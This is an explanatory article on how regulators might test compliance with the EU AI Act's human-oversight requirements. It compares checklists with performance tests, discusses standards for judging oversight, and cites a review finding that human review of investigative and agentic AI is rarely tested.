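The EU's AI Act will require overseers to understand a system's limits, which a regulator can't easily check. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to do so. An auditor could use a checklist, asking for example whether the overseer has had training and whether the system has a stop button. Or researchers could watch overseers at work for a set period and measure whether they detect and correct wrong outputs.

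A checklist takes little effort, but a police force could pass it with reviewers who never catch an error. The physicians who worked with the failing AI had received information about its training data and accuracy and could reject any of its answers, so their oversight would have looked respectable on paper.

Tests of actual performance are better evidence, but they require time and expertise in designing experiments. Langer and colleagues also warn that a result from one setting may not apply in another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests, for instance after a software update or a change of staff. They suggest combining checklists with practical tests, using a test where a checklist doesn't give a clear answer. For police reviewing CSAM flags or face matches, planting test items in the normal workload would make at least part of that testing feasible.

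Schlicker and colleagues propose two possible standards for such a test. Oversight could count as successful if the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or if they do no worse than the person alone. The participants in the face-matching experiment met only the second standard. The physicians did no better than the AI alone while it was working well, and they did worse than physicians working alone once it began to fail. A regulator would need to choose a standard before testing, because a force could otherwise pick whichever one its reviewers met.

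Researchers who build investigative AI seldom run tests like these. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies across nine areas of work, such as collecting information, verifying it and writing reports. Studies in five of the areas proposed some form of human oversight, but researchers had not fully tested its effectiveness in any of the nine. No study of agentic systems, which choose their own tools and carry out several steps in a row, had tested human review at all.

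The review covers public-source intelligence and cybercrime, not CSAM, and selected studies partly by expert judgment, so another team might have chosen a somewhat different set. In one of the few relevant tests it found, ten professional threat hunters, who look for signs of cyberattacks, were as likely to accept fake intelligence reports written by a language model as genuine ones.
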